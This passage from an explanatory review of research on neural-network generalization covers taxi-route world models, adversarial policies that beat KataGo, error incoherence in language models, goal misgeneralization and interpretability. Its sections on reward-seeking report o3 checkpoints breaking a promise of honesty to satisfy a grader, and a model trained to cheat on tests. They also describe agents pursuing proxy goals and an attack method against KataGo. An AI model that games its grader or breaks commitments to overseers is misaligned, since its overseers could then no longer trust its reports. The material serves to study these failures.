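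The drift can also grow and then shrink during training. In the small transformers of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), predictions on extreme inputs moved towards a default between about 23,000 and 80,000 training steps, then away from it until about step 130,000. So a test result from one saved copy of a network may not hold for a later copy.

Some networks' predictions approach a straight line, rather than a constant, in any direction away from the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows this for simple networks built from a common type of neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose such a network has learned $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. If it continues with the curve's slope at $x = 1$, which is 2, it will predict 19 for $x = 10$, where the right answer is 100.

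*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both results are correct under their own conditions. Probabilities can't grow without limit, and many modern networks contain layers that keep activations within bounds, so their outputs can't keep growing linearly. The paper adds that a constant output may be more dangerous than a linear one, because people are less likely to question a plausible medium-sized number than an absurd one.

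### One wrong turn in Manhattan

In other cases, performance collapses after a seemingly minor change. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns ("north, north-west, east"). The transformers learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

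The researchers made three training sets. One contained the shortest paths between pairs of points, another contained paths that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different (a stand-in for traffic), and the third contained random walks. On new pairs of points, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, meaning they used only real streets and ended at the destination. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

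Then the researchers added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a forced turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on "traffic" paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% valid | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
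| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The drop to 69% is worse than it looks. The training set contained 2.9 million shortest paths and 120 million tokens, or about 38 turns per route. If test routes are about as long, and each turn has a 1% chance of being forced, then

$$0.99^{38} \approx 68\%$$

of routes have no forced turn at all. That is almost exactly the share that stayed valid. With a standard error of five percentage points the match can only be rough, but it suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route.

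An observer who knew the training data could have expected some trouble with detours, because a taxi that always follows the shortest path never has to recover from a wrong turn. A network trained on random walks, which include many odd routes, handled detours far better. The same thing happened in Othello, where two networks looked similar on standard tests. When the researchers forced unusual moves, the one trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on artificial games continued to play almost perfectly.

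Standard tests miss the problem because they check one step at a time. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

They proposed a stricter test, which checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The shortest-path network scored only 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network 0.50. They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate. They concluded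 that even the random-walk network was far from having recovered the street map.

### A good map and a weak signal

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached the opposite conclusion, that the network has an accurate map and uses it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. When they overwrote the stored position with another intersection, the network usually made the right move for the new intersection.

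The network's illegal moves come mostly from errors in how it represents the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so a signal for one intersection also slightly activates others. The signal for the true position is normally the strongest, but it weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Background noise also grows as the ride goes on. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network makes a move that would be legal there. That move is often legal at the true position too, because the network stores intersections with the same legal moves close together.

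That combination of a long ride and a distant destination almost never occurred in training. It made up 0.1% of positions on familiar rides, but 5.4% in a test with randomly chosen start and end points. In that test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Strengthening the signal for the true position reduced this to 2.7%. It helped less with forced detours, where the share of rides that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

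The network trained on shortest paths seems to lack a usable map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations, and it completed none of the rides in their detour test. The random-walk network also looks incoherent in Vafa's tests, but it has a good map that it sometimes fails to use. An observer who knows this can tell that it is most at risk of failing late in a ride when it is still far from the destination. Predicting which wrong move it will make is much harder, because that depends on how thousands of overlapping signals interfere.

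A follow-up by Vafa and three co-authors, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), applies a similar idea to physics. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very well. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should learn this new task easily and extend it correctly to new cases. But the formula that best fitted the model's force predictions was nonsensical.

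The model had therefore learned to predict orbits in a way that did not help with forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. The Manhattan reanalysis is a reason for caution about this conclusion, because it shows that a network can contain the right structure and still fail a test designed to detect that structure from the outputs.

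### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The forced turns in the taxi experiments were mostly random, but an opponent who searches for weaknesses can find failures that random tests would almost never reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like the chess program Leela, KataGo combines search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning.

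The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies. Its first strategy was to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

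The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. When the protected KataGo played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. It also won 72% of games against the original KataGo examining 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

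Amateurs can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo only because KataGo badly misjudges certain positions. More search gives limited protection, probably because the search relies on the network's estimates, so a general procedure like search can fail where the network does.

These losses surprised people, but they follow a pattern. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. Anyone who knows the strategy can predict quite well when KataGo will lose. KataGo trained by playing itself, and those games presumably rarely produced such rings, so its good record against strong opponents was weak evidence of how it would handle them. The sorting networks' failures on runs of consecutive integers were also perfectly regular, but someone had to think to test such inputs to find them.

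KataGo's developer later added positions from attacks like these to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested an updated version from May 2024 and found that training the adversary further produced another attack, which used a larger, oblong ring. This attack won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had a higher win rate, so the defence helped. But a network with a general way of judging whether a ring of stones can survive shouldn't be so vulnerable to a bigger one, so the extra training probably taught KataGo to handle only particular kinds of ring.

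### Does a model make the same mistake twice?

Language models add another source of variation, because developers usually have them choose each token partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether models fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or inconsistently, like a "hot mess". They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

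$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose you ask a model a question with four options 100 times, and A is the right answer. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure its squared distance from the right answer. This is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one. If $p_A$ is the share of attempts that chose A, and so on, the average error splits into

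$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-p_A)^2 + p_B^2 + p_C^2 + p_D^2,$$
$$\text{variance} = 1 - (p_A^2 + p_B^2 + p_C^2 + p_D^2).$$

| Answers out of 100 (A is right) | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 100 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A 40, B 60 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A 40, B 20, C 20, D 20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A 25, B 25, C 25, D 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
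| A 90, B 10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, but the second has more consistent errors. The model in the last row, which is right 90% of the time and occasionally slips, has a higher error-incoherence than one that guesses at random, because the measure describes only how errors arise, not how many there are. For a whole test, the researchers add up the variance over all questions and divide it by the total error. Their main results on multiple-choice questions use a related formula based on logarithms, but the version in the table gave similar patterns.

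They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being shut down. The newest of these models came out in May 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

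The clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Part of the reason could be that harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same.

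Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance. The Gemma 3 family followed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

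Averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, and o4-mini's results fitted this prediction. Averaging is easy with exam questions but often impossible when a model acts in the world, because it can't undo the first attempt. Telling models to reason for longer also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but natural differences in reasoning length had a much larger effect.

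Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley in four dimensions. They then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own. As the networks got larger, their average end point moved towards the lowest point faster than the scatter around that average shrank. The researchers take this to mean that networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

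But the toy networks always chose the most likely token, so each would follow the same path from the same start. Their variance comes from 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts. It therefore measures something different from the language-model results, and is closer to measuring whether a network behaves erratically from one input to the next.

### A consistent network can still be erratic

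For language models, error-incoherence compares different attempts at the same question. An auditor needs to predict a model's answers to new questions from its answers to others, which this comparison doesn't test.

Network B has no randomness, so it gives the same wrong answer every time you ask it for 4,738 + 2,645, and its error-incoherence is 0%. Its error-incoherence would still be 0% if training had wired each of its size rules differently, so that its answers to neighbouring sums were unrelated. Suppose that Network A does column addition but makes a random slip in 5% of attempts. Its error-incoherence is at least 95%, yet anyone who can add can predict its answer 19 times out of 20.

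The reason is that the bias term mixes two things. Let $b(x)$ be a network's average error on question $x$. Over many questions,

$$\text{average of } b(x)^2 = \big(\text{average of } b(x)\big)^2 + \text{variance of } b(x) \text{ between questions}.$$

If a network's answer to every sum is 10 too high, its average squared error is 100, all of it from the first term on the right. If a network's answers are 10 too high on half of all sums and 10 too low on the rest, in no apparent order, its average squared error is also 100, but all of it comes from the second term. If both networks are deterministic, both have an error-incoherence of zero, although only the first is easy to predict.

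The language-model experiments capture a little of this variation. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the solved examples that came before each question, though not the question itself, so a model sensitive to those examples would show more variance.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats inconsistency across small changes to a question as a separate type of failure. The survey describes models that solve standard puzzles about what other people believe but do much worse after minor changes in wording, and models that give contradictory moral judgments when someone slightly rephrases the question. Even a model with no randomness could fail in these ways.

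A network can be much more accurate on some questions than on similar ones without being erratic. For example, the lookahead rule for addition is likely to fail on some sums but not on others that look almost the same.

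## When a general procedure serves a goal, what goal does it pursue in new situations?

In Sokoban, the goal is always to get every box onto a target. Most tasks that developers give to AI agents have less clearly defined goals. An agent rewarded for certain results in training may learn to pursue something else that happened to occur alongside those results. If it does, an observer who assumes it has the intended goal will predict the wrong outcome, however well the agent plans.

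The concern about such agents rests on an argument in three steps:

1. A general procedure for planning or navigating keeps working in new situations.
2. Training can only choose between two goals where they call for different behaviour. If a stand-in (often called a proxy) agrees with the intended goal throughout training, an agent that pursues the stand-in earns the same reward.
3. In a new situation where the two come apart, the agent may therefore pursue the stand-in, and do so competently.

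Step 2 repeats the problem of Networks A and B, with goals instead of ways of adding. Step 3 uses "may" because the agreement doesn't determine which of the two the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to favour stand-ins that are easier to learn than the intended goal, or that give feedback more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

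### Better planning, worse results

If the argument is right, making an agent more capable can make its behaviour worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with an agent that has two learned parts. A world model predicts the situation $s'$ that each plan $a$ would lead to, and a reward model $\hat r$ scores that situation. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected score:

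$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\hat r(s').$$

An agent with a better world model normally makes fewer blunders, but if its reward model is systematically wrong, the better world model helps it reach the wrong result.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward model scores the wrong one of two addresses higher. A parcel left there costs the company $10, and a robot that gets lost and comes back costs nothing. With a poor map that gets the robot there 20% of the time, the expected loss is $2 per trip. With a good map that gets it there 95% of the time, the expected loss is $9.50. So the usual remedies for poor generalization may not help here, and some could do harm.

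Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a real agent with this problem. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, the agent learned to follow a bot that knew the order. The researchers replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the new bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though its input included the penalties.

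When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It did worse than an agent that does nothing or moves at random, which usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

### A coin that moved

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which software generates each new level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

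The training levels varied widely except in where the coin was placed. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more randomization helped further. So a developer who knows which feature to vary may be able to fix the problem by changing only a small share of the training levels.

A little variation in the training data isn't always enough to correct the goal an agent learns. In a maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using larger and larger regions. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese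 long before that.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

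The short-episode agent had received points for apples in training and never for a shield, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But preferring shields reduced its reward very little. Step 2 therefore understates the problem, because training can leave a stand-in in place even when it slightly reduces reward.

A third game has keys and chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key, so with $k$ keys and $c$ chests it can open at most

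$$\min(k, c).$$

The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key let it open another chest. When it was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it needed only half the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

In each of these games, the stand-in seems obvious once you've seen how the agent behaves, but it's harder to predict in advance. In another maze experiment, Langosco's group trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training reward favoured colour over shape, so there was little basis for predicting that choice. Langosco and colleagues leave the question of which stand-ins agents tend to learn to future work.

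### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent that runs past a coin and an agent that gets stuck in a corner both score badly. The first failure is called goal misgeneralization, and the second is called capability failure. Shah and colleagues distinguish them with two definitions. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few extra training examples, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if an observer can view the model as doing that task well without any tuning.

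Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

- The model is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behaviour isn't consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The agent with the upside-down view fails the last condition because it gets stuck and so doesn't do any task well. A model that pursues something else because it can't do the intended task fails the first condition.

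Langosco's group proposed a more mathematical test, which compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One is that it's pursuing some goal, and the other is that it's a mere device, following a fixed rule that serves no goal. If both start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{goal-directed} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}.$$

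The test was tried in a small grid world on a path to the place where the goal used to be. The path was about eight million times more likely if the agent was pursuing a goal than under the alternative explanation, so the test classified it as goal-directed. A path that repeated memorized moves from a new starting point and got stuck received only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. But the test needs a list of every goal the agent might have, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible outside toy worlds.

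Neither definition refers to what happens inside the network. Shah's doesn't require the model to represent a goal, so a model that runs a single heuristic can meet it. One of Shah's examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten examples of asking the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression such as "j + o − 6". When the researchers gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer. But the model could also have asked the question because it was copying the pattern of the examples, which isn't planning.

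The early examples were also sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023). Most came from games that researchers had built to produce the effect. Since then, researchers have looked for wrong goals in large language models trained for real use.

### Models that aim at the grader

Developers now train language models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. In every task, a high score is therefore a stand-in for the goal the developers intended. A model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. When the grader makes a mistake, the second model scores higher.

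*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour. The researchers couldn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because the model might not believe them or might recognize a test. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between a grader's coding style and the users' style, it treated the choice as a test and chose the users' style.

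The researchers therefore took two copies of a model and trained each a little further on a different set of invented documents. One set described graders that reward finishing the task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task in which the model had explicitly promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

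They did this with two checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, if documents said graders reward task completion | Broke the promise, if documents said graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
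| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents said that graders reward task completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The other set of documents almost stopped it from breaking promises. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Both sets made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because so much of their text was about honesty, so the gap between the two sets is more informative than either rate alone.

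The same trend appeared in trivial matters. Højmark's group instilled beliefs about three coding habits, such as using double quotes, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference grew as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the shift changed comparatively little. The group also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

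Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of this. In tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 but didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training differs from o3's in many ways, so it's hard to tell which difference matters.

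An observer who knows what the late o3 checkpoint, a reward-seeker, believes about its grader can predict its behaviour quite well, at least in the promise task. Prediction is harder when there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval the model was tracking is then undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intended. A reward-seeker might then behave badly, or it might do what it thinks a good grader would have rewarded. Network B's size rules had a similar gap on four-digit sums, where several extensions fitted the same training behaviour.

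### Why more varied training might not help

In CoinRun, more varied training removed the stand-in goal. *Physics of RL*, an online essay with a toy mathematical model, argues that variety could instead increase reward-seeking. In the essay, an AI model can approach each training environment either by reasoning about the grader or by using skills specific to that environment. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common. Reasoning about the grader can be useful in every environment, so if it becomes more common in one, it can become more common in the others too.

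A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that after each round of training, the share of attempts using each approach is proportional to its previous share times its success rate. Grader reasoning starts in 1% of attempts and succeeds 60% of the time. The local skill succeeds 30% of the time at first, then 40%, then 50%, and then stays at 60%. In a single environment, the odds of grader reasoning grow by a factor of

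$$\frac{0.6}{0.3}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.6}{0.5} = 3.6$$

before the local skill catches up. The odds go from 1:99 to 3.6:99, which is a share of only 3.5%.

Now train on $N$ environments at once. Suppose the habit of thinking about the grader carries over between environments at 20% strength, while local skills don't carry over at all. The odds in each environment then grow by a factor of

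$$3.6^{\,1+0.2(N-1)}.$$

| Number of environments | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 32% | 4.5% |
| 21 | 86% | 38% |
| 31 | 99% | 89% |

A habit that stays rare in one environment can become dominant when there are many environments, and a rarer habit needs more of them. The essay's simulations, in which both approaches improve with use, show the same trend.

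The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If the local skills also carried over and reached 60% after a single round, the factor would be 2 instead of 3.6, and with 21 environments, grader reasoning would end at 24% instead of 86%. If grader reasoning started with no advantage, its share wouldn't change in this simplified version. The essay describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that getting better at a task with one approach doesn't help the other.

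A reader of the essay objected that arithmetic probably generalizes well across environments too, and it isn't reward-seeking. The mechanism favours anything useful in many environments, and thinking about the grader is only one candidate.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework held up in experiments on different models and training set-ups.

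Another essay, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, stresses that the result can depend on which strategies a model tries first, because a strategy that succeeds early is reinforced and then tried more often. The two columns of the table differ for the same reason. If this is right, training before reinforcement learning may affect which goal a model ends up with, even if the rewards are the same.

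### Good dispositions can carry over too

If behaviour that works across many situations carries over to new ones, honesty might carry over as well as reward-seeking. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by replacing 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. They compared this model with one that had received the same amount of training without those conversations. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

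A narrower version of the experiment is stronger evidence of transfer. The special data came only from conversations about health, but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. For example, its score for not cheating on coding tasks with no honest solution rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Rules about medical conversations could hardly produce that result. The researchers also tried keeping the multi-domain conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. They found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests, so the rewards were responsible and not just the subject matter.

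The training also made good behaviour harder to undo. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests by 0.25 and the specially trained model's by 0.12. The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice and checked whether they got worse in other respects. Scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 in a model that had received no reinforcement learning and by 0.08 in the specially trained one. Because the first model had received none, any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

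In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with their own data on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but it didn't improve results in separate audits. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

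These findings are compatible because some training changes a disposition that affects many situations, while other training teaches a response to one kind of situation. Both can look the same on familiar tests, as they did in Kutasov's experiment, so a developer needs unrelated tests to tell which has happened.

Some evidence also suggests that models don't have a single disposition that is good or bad as a whole. Jagadeesh's team compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models. The average correlation between two tests was 0.11. That's more than chance would produce, but you usually can't tell much about a model's score on one test from its score on another.

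### Is there one goal to misgeneralize?

The three-step argument treats an agent as a general procedure plus a separate goal. If the goal is a collection of rules that apply in different contexts, we can't predict what the agent will do just from knowing that its planning is general.

The CoinRun agent was trained with two components that seem to have learned different goals: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was high at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times that it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right", the critic had learned something like "reach the wall", and neither had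 learned "get the coin". But "move right" doesn't fully describe the actor's behavior, because agents that had always trained with the coin at the end still picked up a moved coin more often than they would have by accident.

The agent with the monsters and shields is also hard to describe with one goal. In long episodes, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on such episodes. Its behaviour fell somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and preferring shields everywhere.

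In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues examined the internals of a network from the cheese experiments. Its training mazes had the cheese near the upper right corner. They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, so the mouse heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. Eleven channels in the network tracked the cheese's location, and the researchers could partly control where the mouse went by editing those channels.

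The network can therefore navigate mazes well while competing tendencies determine where it goes. To predict where it will go in a given maze, an observer who knows both tendencies still has to know which will be stronger there. Predicting a heuristic ensemble from a list of its rules poses the same kind of problem, but for the network's answer rather than its goal.

Ngo and colleagues expect more capable systems to have broader and more coherent goals. Their main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", so training that favours simple solutions would favour the broader goal. This is plausible for language models, which learn general concepts from text before any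 reinforcement learning, whereas the maze and CoinRun agents were trained from scratch. But one example of transfer between languages only weakly supports a general claim about goals, and Lindsey's report of narrow effects is evidence against it.

These experiments also give too little support for step 1, that competence carries over. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes what the agent should aim at but leaves the enemies, obstacles and controls as they were, so it's unsurprising that the agent stays competent. Many real changes affect both the right goal and the difficulty of the task. The Sokoban network's plans faded on large boards, and Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistency made up a larger share of language models' errors when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

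Some agents with a wrong goal pursue even that goal incompetently. The game with keys and chests shows collected keys in a corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys, leaving the remaining chests unopened. An observer who had correctly inferred that its goal was to collect keys would have expected it to look for the next one in the maze.

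## Can looking inside a network predict what it will do on inputs it has never seen?

Most of the explanations so far, including those for the Sokoban and sorting networks, came after the networks had failed. The lookahead rule for addition did better, since it identifies the sums a model is more likely to get wrong from the questions alone. For inspection to be useful before deployment, an observer has to study a network on familiar inputs and then correctly predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

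### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Two rules fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, as in the C-RASP bracket program but with no set limit on depth. The new test strings, such as "))((", have equal counts but bad nesting, so only the equal-count rule accepts them.

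| String | Kind | Equal counts | Nesting | First symbol is "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | familiar | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() | familiar | reject | reject | accept |
| ))(( | new | accept | reject | reject |
|)( | new | accept | reject | accept |

All 270 networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On new strings, one group followed the equal-count rule and another tended to follow the nesting rule. A third group, which the researchers hadn't planned for, accepted a new string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. This heuristic would misclassify a quarter of the familiar strings, so these networks must have used a different method on those.

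Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early in training. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule had earlier matched the heuristic's scores on new strings. The heuristic remained only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights the network doesn't need. It remained in 18 of those 30 networks, while every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up with the equal-count rule. If the explanation is right, a heuristic with no visible effect on familiar inputs can still determine the answer on new ones.

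The rule a network learned also depended on its depth. No one-layer network learned nesting, and two-layer networks leaned towards it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards equal counts but two-layer networks towards nesting, so it's hard to claim that training favours the simpler rule without specifying which network it is simpler for. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

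Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, while only 28 rejected at least 90% of them and only three rejected them all. Most of the two-layer networks rejected between 20% and 90%. These results are less clear-cut than the researchers' conclusion that networks follow one rule or another, with little in between.

### Reading the rule from attention

The networks classify each string at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at how strongly each attention head attends from that marker to each bracket. They call a position a violation if the string up to and including that position has more closing brackets than opening ones. In "))((", the first three positions are violations and the fourth isn't. A network that follows the nesting rule must detect whether a string contains any violations, so a head that attends differently to violations than to other positions is a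 natural sign of that rule.

A head counted as "hierarchical" if its attention perfectly separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. Nearly all such heads were either violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the violations, or sign-matching heads, which attend to whichever kind of position the last bracket belongs to. On ")(((", a violation-detecting head attends to the first bracket and a sign-matching head to the other three. On "()))", both attend to the last two.

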